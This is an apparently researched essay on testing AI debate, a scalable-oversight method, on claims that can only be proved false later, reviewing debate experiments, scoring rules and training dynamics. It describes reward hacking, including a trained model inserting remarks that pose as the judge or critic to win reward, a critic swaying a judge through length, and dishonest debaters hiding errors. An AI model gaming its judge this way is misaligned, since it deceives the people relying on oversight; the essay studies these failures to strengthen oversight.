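# Testing AI debate on claims that can only be proved false later

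## How AI debate works, and which claims cannot be checked when it ends

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably assess on their own. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model and who decides which system is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the idea, and researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, logic puzzles and programming problems. In nearly all of this work, the experimenters had the correct answers before the debate began.

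Many claims that matter in practice cannot be checked when someone has to act on them. A program may contain a flaw that nobody has found, an event may or may not happen next spring, and a plan may fail for reasons that appear only once people carry it out. A judge can still hear a debate on such a claim and give a verdict, but only what happens later can show whether the verdict was correct.

### The game

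In AI debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to favour the agent that said the most useful true thing. Because the game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

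Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. If the debate had ended before Bob's reply, the judge would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. A short debate can represent the enormous set of possible arguments because each agent picks the most damaging reply it can find, and if the best objection fails, the weaker ones would presumably have failed too. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's companion piece for general readers, compares the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses and describes how the dispute narrows until it reaches a claim simple enough to judge directly.

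Debate is meant to address a problem with training AI on human approval. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and can recognise success at others they cannot perform, such as a simulated robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI could point out a flaw, but it might be mistaken, and then its mistake would need pointing out too. In debate, two AIs continue this exchange of objections and a human judges it. Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. If the algorithm can only check a single proposed solution, it can supervise problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. If the algorithm judges a debate between two perfect players, it can supervise everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve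 with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. As far as anyone knows, PSPACE is much larger than NP. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot say whether an opening move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to establish by experiment in each setting. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports exceptions. In debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Their simplest example concerns a huge number that is known to have prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some value and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these statements must be false but cannot tell which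 without factoring the number. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees, but only for problems that are sufficiently stable, which means roughly that small errors in the intermediate steps do not change the answer. The claim that a program has no bugs seems unlikely to qualify, since one bad line is enough to make it false.

### Verdicts as reward and verdicts as advice

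A debate's verdict can serve two purposes, and a test's designers must specify which one they are testing. In the original proposal, the verdict is a training reward. The agents play many debates, the training algorithm reinforces whatever won, and the resulting model should give answers it could defend. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the agents can stop once they have stated their answers, so the user may never see a debate.

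*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example. One model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes are for Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The experimenters had a reference answer for every problem but used these answers only for measurement, not for the debate reward, reasoning that anyone who had such answers for a real task would train on them directly. In the comparison runs without Bob, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, so anyone looking only at the reward would have thought training was going well.

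When the verdict serves as advice, a person with a decision to make listens to the debate, or reads the verdict of a model that did, and then acts. No model is trained on the verdict. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also ran debates without training the models on the verdicts, though its purpose was to estimate how good a training signal debate would give. The paper points out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only when the debaters have already finished training against the judge. Good advice from debaters without that training is therefore encouraging for the use of debate in training, but does not test it.

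Errors also have different consequences in training and in advice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) observes that a judge who endorses a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. In advice, neither kind of error is worse as a general rule. Wrongly rejecting a safe software update may delay it by a week, but wrongly rejecting an evacuation plan may lead to deaths. An adviser can also say "probably" and leave the person to wait, buy insurance or find out more, whereas a training algorithm needs a number straight away.

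### Consultancy

To test whether debate helps a judge, researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, with human experts as well as AI ones. The experimenters assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the incorrect answer otherwise, and doubled its length limit so that the judge read as much per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model whose raters cannot tell true from false may learn to sound truthful.

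Consultancy with an assigned answer is a rather easy baseline to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues say, because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time and so misleads the judge by design. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues use a version in which the AI produces its own solution and then argues for it, so it differs from debate only in lacking a critic. This version seems the fairer comparison for someone deciding whether to pay for a second AI, since an ordinary assistant also argues for its own answers.

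Assigned consultancy is convenient for claims with no answer key because the experimenters can toss a coin to decide whether the consultant argues "yes" or "no". The consultant then argues for the eventual outcome half the time, whatever that outcome turns out to be.

### What "uncheckable" means

Ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenters know independently of the debate. For a mathematics problem, it is the reference answer in the dataset. Resolution is the event or check that settles whether a claim was true. The horizon is the time, or number of steps, between the verdict and the resolution. An experiment with an answer key has a horizon of zero because the experimenters could resolve the question before the debate.

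*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early plan for testing debate with human participants, describes a dilemma. Debate is meant for problems with no other source of ground truth, since if one existed, developers would train on it directly. But without ground truth, experimenters cannot measure whether a debate gave the right answer. The paper proposes starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge cannot. Another solution is delayed resolution, in which nobody knows the answer when the judge rules, as in real use, but the experimenters learn it later and can then score the ruling.

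A claim is uncheckable at the end of a debate when the evidence that would refute it is not yet available to anyone, including the judge and the debaters. Evidence means something a debater could show the judge, such as an input that crashes the program, a record of the event or a measured result. Many claims that people loosely call uncheckable do not meet this definition, because the refutation exists and the difficulty is conveying it to the judge. In the reading-comprehension experiments, the judge has not seen the story, but both debaters have and can quote from it. In a dispute over a thousand-page proof, a debater may know exactly which line is wrong but struggle to make the judge see the error.

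Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if the judge never gets to see the coin. When a claim is uncheckable, the debaters don't know the answer either. Refuting a lie requires grounds for thinking it is a lie. Two debaters arguing about next year's election don't know who will win, so they can lie only about the present, such as what the polls show or how often polls have been wrong, and about how much confidence the evidence justifies. The central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, can therefore hold only for statements of these kinds.

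The formal theory of debate mostly assumes that an answer already exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models training as a series of rounds. In each round, the debaters receive the judge's verdict, while the environment records the true label but never reveals it. A mistake is a mismatch between the proposed answer and that hidden label. One of the paper's motivating examples is a function from the current state of the world to the desired action, which it says can be hard for people to compute because of long-term planning. But its definition of a valid judge requires every input to have exactly one answer that a debater can defend against every possible reply. That is reasonable when the question is whether a piece of code contains a bug, because the code determines the answer. It is hard to see how any judge could meet this requirement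 for an event that depends partly on luck.

### Bugs, forecasts and plans

A perfect judge would draw every conclusion that the evidence now in the world supports. At the end of a debate, such a judge could say more about some kinds of claims than others.

The claim that an operating system has no exploitable flaw can be false because of a latent bug, a defect already in the code that no test or user has yet triggered. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug of this kind in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Two debaters arguing about that code ten years earlier would have had the same lines in front of them. Those lines contained everything needed to refute the claim of safety, though nobody had worked it out, so a perfect judge could have given a definite verdict. A real judge has to settle for a probability, based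 on how thoroughly the debaters searched and how often similar code has turned out to be faulty, unless one of them produces an input that triggers a flaw or a proof that none exists. Anyone with more time, better tools or more computing power, including a stronger pair of debaters, could know more. A wrong verdict may therefore result from a weak search and be only weak evidence against debate as a method.

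A crash or a successful attack refutes the claim that the code is sound, but no amount of time without one confirms it. A tester who settled the OpenBSD case after twenty years would have wrongly marked "no such flaw" as correct.

A forecast is different because its answer does not exist yet. Suppose the claim is that a particular rocket will reach orbit by 30 June. The engineers working on it know more than outside analysts, and a debater with access to their test reports would know more than one without. But expertise cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from weather and random part failures, so even a perfect judge could only give a probability. The claim is simple to resolve later, as long as someone wrote down in advance what counts as reaching orbit and who decides.

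Claims that compare plans or policies are harder to check, because waiting reveals only the results of the one chosen. For example, a hospital might have to choose between moving all its patient records to a new system in one weekend and moving them ward by ward over six months. An AI recommends the weekend move, and the debate is over whether it will cause less disruption. If the hospital follows the advice and loses two days of records, it learns that the weekend move went badly but not how the slower move would have gone, which might have been worse. If it chooses the slower move, it never finds out how the weekend move would have gone. Even if a perfect judge gave a probability for each outcome under each option, later events would provide evidence about only the probabilities for the option chosen.

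Other hospitals that have made the same move could know more about the odds, and a pilot on one ward would help. The closest anyone can come to settling the comparison itself is to randomly assign many similar hospitals to one option or the other. That gives an average difference, which may not hold for this particular hospital. Also, when people act on the judge's verdicts, they record outcomes only for the plans that the judge approved, so they eventually discover bad approvals but not bad rejections.

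### Why a false forecast may have been a good answer

Suppose all the existing evidence supports a 70% chance that the rocket reaches orbit in time. A judge who reports 70% has made no mistake, even if a valve then sticks and the rocket misses the date. Among a hundred claims of this kind, about thirty would fail, and a perfect judge forced to answer yes or no would say yes every time and be right about seventy times. No judge could expect to do better, so it would be wrong to conclude from 70% accuracy on such claims that debate had left three errors in ten uncorrected. Similarly, a judge who said 99% and happened to be right gave a worse answer than the evidence allowed.

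The same point applies to incentives in training. Barnes and Christiano consider a statement that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever came closer to what actually happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so training to win will produce overconfidence. They propose using a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater its best expected score when it states the probability it actually believes. The logarithmic rule, for example, takes the logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what happened. Using base 2, the honest debater averages about −0.14 and the dishonest one about −0.27, because the dishonest one loses far more points when the statement turns out to be false. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, also rewards honest probabilities.

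Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2018. They suggest that when an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, each debater should state how confident they are in each point, so that the opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. They also want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Both ideas suit forecasts well, but Irving and colleagues caution that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

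### What a tester has to choose

The first step is to identify the kind of claim, which determines whether a definite answer exists at the time of the verdict. Everyday claims tend to mix several kinds. "This update is safe to install on Friday" is partly about bugs already in the update, partly about what users will do over the weekend, and partly about whether waiting until Monday would be safer. Unless the tester splits the claim into these parts, problems over the weekend won't reveal which part the judge got wrong.

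The time a claim takes to resolve also matters. A claim that resolves in three weeks gives results quickly, but an informed judge may find it nearly settled already. One that resolves in ten years will still be open when the models that debated it are no longer in use. Claims about bugs have no deadline of their own, so the tester has to set one. The cleanest way is to write it into the claim, as in "nobody will report a crash of this type within twelve months." The claim is then a forecast of whether anyone will find and report such a crash, so code that few people use will look safer than it is.

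A tester can either wait for the outcome or use a past case whose outcome is already known. The past case can be a retrospective question, which events have already settled, or old code whose bugs were found later. The models and the judge should not know the outcome, so the tester has to prevent leakage, which is information about the outcome reaching a debater or judge before the verdict.

The meaning of a good result depends on what debate is compared with. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues regard a win over consultancy as encouraging, and say that a clear advantage over the judge answering alone would be strong evidence for debate. A forecasting test should probably include both comparisons, along with open consultancy if the aim is to advise people who would otherwise ask a single assistant.

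The last step is to score the judge. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities, scored them with the logarithmic rule and subtracted 0.05 for every extra round, which gave judges a reason to stop once further argument was unlikely to help. Counting right and wrong verdicts is simpler, but it is misleading when most claims turn out the same way. If 95 of every 100 code changes cause no trouble, a judge who ignores the debate and always answers "no bug" will be right 95% of the time. Elasky and colleagues avoided plain accuracy for a related reason, since judges in consultancy tend to agree with whatever the AI proposes. They used a measure that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers.

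## What existing debate experiments measure

Most of the evidence on whether debate helps a judge comes from one kind of test, in which the judge answers a question about a short story that only the debaters have read. Later experiments covered science, mathematics, code and disputed health claims. In all of them, the experimenters could determine the correct answer on the day of the debate.

### A story the judge has not read

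Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected the questions that most of these tests use in *QuALITY*. They paid writers to read a text of 1,500 to 6,000 words and write ten multiple-choice questions about it, each with four possible answers. Three to five other people read the whole text without a time limit and answered the questions. A question stayed in the dataset only if a majority agreed on its answer and most readers found it answerable and unambiguous. About 88% of the questions met both conditions. Five more people tried each question with only 45 seconds to skim the text, and the question counted as hard if most of them got it wrong.

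The ground truth in these experiments is the answer that people with all the evidence agreed on. Debate researchers mostly use the hard questions, and mostly those about old science-fiction stories, because a judge can't guess their plots from general knowledge.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known version of the test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They took hard questions on which all the unhurried readers had agreed, and kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each. Two copies of a language model each defended one answer. Both copies had the full story, typically about 5,000 words, while the judge had only the question and the two answers. The debaters wrote at the same time for three rounds, each using at most 150 words per round. When a debater quoted the story, a program checked the quotation against the text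 and marked it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. After the third round, the judge picked an answer.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes, for example, a question about what an alien ship mainly cares about. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer replaces the master with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer pointed out that the ship speaks of several masters who want the captives undamaged, as bounty hunters would. The opponent replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the line "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." Anyone with the story can confirm both points in a minute or two.

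### Early failures and later gains

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people write a short argument for each answer and attach up to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and this material. The excerpts made them more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further. One possible reason is that the two writers had worked separately, so neither had answered the other. A two-turn experiment therefore added rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes, but the arguments still did not help.

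Michael and colleagues changed several things at once in 2023. They hid the story from the judge completely, recruited most of their debaters from a university debate team, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points. They found no significant difference between the two with GPT-4 debaters, who quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did and often repeated quotations.

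Khan and colleagues then got a large gain with AI debaters. The debating model wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | people | people, with limited time to consult the story | 74.8% | not run | 72.2% |
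| Michael and colleagues | people | people | not run | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | not run | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The figures are the percentages of questions that the judges answered correctly. In the two-turn experiment, the judges who saw no arguments still had the excerpts, and the small difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Unaided model judges scored 48%, which is about chance. The stories are in the public domain and were probably in the models' training data, but the score suggests that this did not help the models answer the questions.

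Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Training seems to help too. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model on debates against itself. On the harder questions, their judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate, compared with 56.7% to 62.0% after three kinds of consultancy.

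It is less clear how much of the gain comes from arguing. Khan and colleagues tested debates with only quotations, debates with only arguments, and the usual kind with both. Judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone, which agrees with Parrish and colleagues' finding that excerpts helped and arguments did not. A good part of debate's success on these stories may therefore come from having two motivated readers search a long text for the passage that matters. This search is useful only if the text contains such a passage.

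### What the story settles in advance

There are at least four differences between a question about a story and a claim that can only be proved false later, and each one prevents the experiment from showing a way debate could fail.

In the story experiments, the story contains the decisive evidence, and a debater can quote it. Khan and colleagues say that their results hold only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, they note, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge couldn't find out. Two debaters arguing about next year's inflation are in roughly this position, because both may give coherent accounts that fit every published figure but predict opposite things. The story experiments can't show whether a judge would then stay near 50% or side with the more persuasive debater.

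Judges' mistakes about the stories also suggest how much debate depends on evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. More skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes. On a forecast, however, even a perfect search can turn up no decisive evidence. Latent bugs are closer to the stories in this respect, since the faulty line is already in the code.

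Chance plays no part in the stories either. Once the judge has seen the right passage, they should usually be nearly certain. In one of Khan and colleagues' human conditions, about two thirds of the questions remained after excluding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, and judges were right on 94% of those. But if the evidence supports a 70% chance that a bridge will open on schedule, two forceful advocates, one for yes and one for no, might leave the judge at 95%. Questions about a story can hardly reveal such overconfidence, because very few of them have 70% as their best final answer. The usual design also assigns nobody to argue for 70%.

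Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards how correct the official answers were, and the debaters rated about 10% of them completely arguable. The researchers estimated from these ratings that a judge could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, so the judges' 84% should be compared with that ceiling rather than with 100%. Nobody knows the corresponding ceiling for a batch of forecasts.

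In story experiments, researchers can also tell judges how they are doing. Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer as soon as a debate ended, because they wanted judges to learn from mistakes and become as effective as possible with limited data. They acknowledge that a debate system in real use might not have such feedback. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues kept the better-scoring half of their judges after a pilot and told them after each question how much bonus they had earned. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after an initial training period, and their judges still reached 88% accuracy, so constant feedback isn't essential once judges know the task.

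Initial training is also a problem with delayed claims. A judge who hears five debates a week about events a year away will give about 260 verdicts before learning whether the first was right. During that year, the judge may adopt a bad rule of thumb and have no reason to drop it. Several judges in the two-turn experiment said they had chosen the answer with the more detailed argument. On story questions, a judge who relies on detail soon loses money. A test with quick answers therefore can't show how judges' habits develop when nothing corrects them.

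Finally, the experimenters choose both answers for the debaters, and the wrong one is wrong from the start. In ordinary use, an AI asked for a plan can choose among many, including plans whose flaws will appear only after the judge has approved them. If approval is rewarded immediately, training could favour such plans. Debaters in these experiments can't choose their answers, so however long the experiments run, they could miss a tendency to pick claims that fail late.

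### New subjects, same timing

In 2024 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran debates on nine datasets covering reading, science, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout. On tasks where only the debaters could see a text, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge model. But judges did best on these tasks when they could read the text themselves. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. These results are what one would expect if debate mainly supplies missing evidence, though the researchers also suspect that models have had much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates.

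The nine datasets differ in the gap between judge and debaters, which may be in information or ability. All nine came with answer labels, so they don't differ in when the answer becomes available.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 judges assess factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already hold strong opinions. Half the judges held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. Debate between two AI models raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it slightly lower than before, at 60.0%. Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335.

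Experts had already checked the 121 claims in this experiment against journal articles. The researchers also screened the claims for suitability, and one criterion, taken from earlier guidance on datasets for this kind of research, was to avoid "highly time-dependent content". That makes sense for a fact-checking dataset, whose labels should still be right next year, but it also removes many claims that would be useful for testing debate on questions only time can settle. A pandemic raises many such questions, such as whether a variant will spread or whether hospitals will run out of beds.

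In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general subject, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve after consultancy. This is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy in choosing between two statements is still a weak basis for acting on any one verdict. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

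The results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers did not alter the models' own beliefs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models presumably started so high because they had seen most of the facts in training. They could not have seen the outcome of next spring's election, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would judge a debate on it. Like the COVID-19 claims, the claims in the 100 pairs were labeled true or false before the debates.

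#### Code, puzzles and a condition for success

Elasky and colleagues, in experiments published in May 2026, tested debate on programs and logic puzzles, which are closer to the work AI systems now do. A strong model solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges it. The judge sees the whole problem and solution, so there is no hidden text to retrieve. On the researchers' balanced measure of judging accuracy, debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, with no clear difference for the other two.

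In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic had said without testing it. With one pair of OpenAI's open models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct consultancy verdicts the researchers reviewed, but in only 16% to 31% of the correct debate verdicts. Having a critic seems to have made this judge do less of its own checking. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but the two conditions are plausible, and someone planning a test can look for them.

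The critic's advantage is harder to measure when claims can only be proved false later. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring it on the kind of problem where debate will be used. For programming puzzles, researchers can run the critic and judge on problems with known solutions, but for claims about next year, they have to wait a year or find past cases whose outcomes neither model knows. The judge also can't check objections as fully. If a critic says that a program crashes on an empty list, the judge can trace the code to find out. If the objection is that a supplier will go bankrupt before delivering, the judge can check the supplier's accounts but can't yet confirm the bankruptcy.

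Elasky and colleagues describe code and logic as testbeds and name long-horizon planning among the eventual uses, but they don't claim that their results carry over to it. In their experiments, a set of tests determines whether a program is correct, and a hidden target grid determines whether a puzzle answer is. Tests can differ from the written specification, as the researchers found when they used debate transcripts to examine another coding benchmark. A program with a latent bug can also pass every test, and this design would count it as correct.

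#### Training with a critic

The strongest recent evidence for debate comes from training experiments published by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues in August 2026. A model solved mathematics problems, and a fixed, weaker judge decided its reward, with or without a critic. Without the critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to whether the answers were correct. The model had learned to insert remarks in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and did so in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. With the critic, the judge kept roughly its initial reliability for much longer.

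Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The researchers consider this gain less important than accuracy holding up after the peak. Someone training on a task without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that gets worse after its peak is dangerous even if the peak is high.

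In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, and the judge, swayed by their length, sided with it nearly every time. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default teach the players to exploit the judge.

The mathematics and code experiments relax one restriction of the story design, because the model writes its own answer and can learn to prefer answers that are easy to defend. But it can't choose an answer that is correct when given and turns out wrong months later. When the mathematics model fooled its judge, the researchers could see accuracy falling as the reward rose. With a one-year horizon, the reward would have risen just the same, but the researchers couldn't have measured accuracy until the following year. Kenton,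 Janzer and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits extend to tasks without checkable answers.

### How far known answers can take a test

One good reason to run experiments with known answers is that researchers can study the judge's mistakes. Michael and colleagues traced a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates to judges who had stopped after a single round, and suggested requiring at least one more. They could identify these mistakes only because they had the answers. Getting answers quickly also lets researchers revise their methods quickly. Khan and colleagues refined their procedure with human judges over five weeks and seven batches of questions. If each batch had taken a year to resolve, the same work would have taken seven years.

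The answers to delayed claims arrive too late to help with the next batch. This is a strong reason to start with questions whose answers are already known, and any team planning a year-long test should probably find the flaws in its procedure through debates about short stories first.

The other part of the defence is that a method which fails on easy cases is unlikely to succeed on harder ones. A judge who can't identify the right answer when a debater has shown them the decisive sentence probably won't do better when there is no such sentence. This seems a good reason to use easy cases to rule out bad protocols and weak judges, but failure on them has been a poor guide to whether debate itself can work. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions. A year later Michael and colleagues found a clear benefit with questions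 from the same dataset, after changing the debaters and hiding the story from the judge. Debate may also fail to help only because the judge didn't need help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found small gains on tasks without a hidden text, but their judges could attempt those questions themselves. A judge with no idea whether a plan will work might gain more from debate.

People who are right 88% of the time about stories they haven't read can evidently use a debate to find out what a document says. This should help them judge the parts of a claim that concern the present, even if the claim can only be proved false later. But the 88% was measured on questions with known answers, so it isn't a guide to how often judges will be right when both debaters describe the present correctly and still disagree about what will happen.

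## What happens when reward is paid before the outcome is known

When developers train a model on debate verdicts, the model is rewarded as soon as the judge decides, and nothing that happens later can change that reward. Training therefore favours answers that look right at the end of the debate. For a short mathematics problem with a competent judge, most such answers are right. But a building plan or a large program can have flaws that nobody can point to for months, and training does not discourage them. A delayed-resolution test must be able to reveal this failure.

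### One thousand answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and after each debate a judge accepts or rejects the answer. The numbers here are invented.

| Kind of answer | Answers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 800 |
| Has a flaw an opponent can show in the debate | 100 | 10 |
| Has a flaw that appears later | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 |

An auditor who rechecks the 900 accepted answers that week will find the 10 whose flaws an opponent could have shown, which gives a measured error of about 1%. Another 90 prove false over the next year, so the true error is 100 in 900, or about 11%. A more careful auditor would not have caught those 90, because nobody yet had the evidence against them.

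Training can widen the gap. In a crude form of training, each new batch contains every kind of answer in proportion to how many the judge accepted last time. If the judge accepts 95% of late-failing answers and only 85% of sound ones, the share of late-failing answers grows with each batch. A judge might favor late-failing answers when sound ones have a visible drawback. For example, a sound budget for renovating an old house sets money aside for problems behind the walls. A budget without that reserve is cheaper, and nobody can point to a problem until the builders open the walls.

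Training starts with one late-failing answer for every eight sound ones, so late-failing answers make up 11% of these two groups. Each round multiplies that ratio by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. After ten rounds the ratio has roughly tripled, and the late-failing share is about 28%. By the nineteenth round, late-failing answers outnumber sound ones. Answers with flaws an opponent can show almost disappear after two rounds if the judge still accepts only 10% of them. The combined acceptance rate for the other two groups rises from 86% to 88% over the ten rounds. A developer watching the training would see more approval and fewer detectable errors while the share of late-failing answers grew.

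The result depends on which answers the judge accepts more often. If the judge accepts 100% of sound answers and 90% of late-failing ones, as in the table, ten rounds would shrink the late-failing share from 11% to about 4%. Training would then remove late flaws, but far more slowly than flaws an opponent can show.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same rule for a common training method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let *J* be the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for incorrect ones, and let *p* be the share of incorrect answers. Then *p* changes at the rate −η(*J*/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)², where η is the learning speed and σ measures how much the rewards vary. The share of incorrect answers therefore rises toward one if *J* is negative and falls toward zero if *J* is positive,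 in which case a noisy judge only slows the fall. When the researchers trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

A tester who measures *J* only before training could be badly misled. In the selection example, the judge initially accepts 10 of the answers with flaws an opponent can show and 95 of the late-failing ones, or 52.5% of all wrong answers. It accepts 85% of sound answers, so *J* is 0.325. But training soon removes the flaws an opponent can show, so nearly all the remaining wrong answers fail late, and *J* falls towards −0.10 even though the judge hasn't changed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which tested the effects of faulty automatic checkers on training, similarly warns that a checker's average error rate at the start is a poor guide to how much it will harm training.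 A delayed-resolution test of debate as a training method therefore has to score answers from several stages of training.

Only some late failures can spread this way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors in a reward from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, and only if its answers already have that property often enough for training to reinforce it. Training can therefore reinforce a habit of leaving the reserve out of a budget, but it has no such habit to reinforce when a plan fails because of a freak storm.

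In one study, flawed answers earned reward without becoming more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained some small code models with a benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, and others with about a hundred extra tests per problem instead. In the main model, nearly half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones had genuine bugs. Yet the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the two versions' final scores on new problems were within a fraction of a percentage point of each other. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. The selection example suggests that this may be because a correct program passes every valid test, so weak tests can't favour a buggy program over a correct one, whereas a judge who listens to arguments can favour a wrong answer over a right one.

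### Foresight and hindsight

One possible remedy is to ask the evaluator for a verdict only after showing them the outcome. If the real outcome is years away, a simulated one might be enough. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of why this could work and calls the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

In their model, an adviser talks with a user, and the user then acts for *N* steps. The user's utility is the sum of the rewards from those steps, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. When the conversation ends, none of this has happened yet, so an evaluator has to estimate it. Let *z* be the user's state of mind after the conversation, *s* a possible state of the world, and EU(*s*, *z*) the utility to expect if the world is in state *s* and the user acts on *z*. There are two ways to average over the possible states:

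- Foresight value is the average of EU(*s*, *z*) over the states the person believes possible, given *z*.
- Hindsight value is the average of EU(*s*, *z*) over the states a simulator considers possible.

The adviser's words shape *z*, so the adviser can raise the foresight value either by leading the user to act better or just by making the user more optimistic. If the simulator never sees the conversation, the adviser can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

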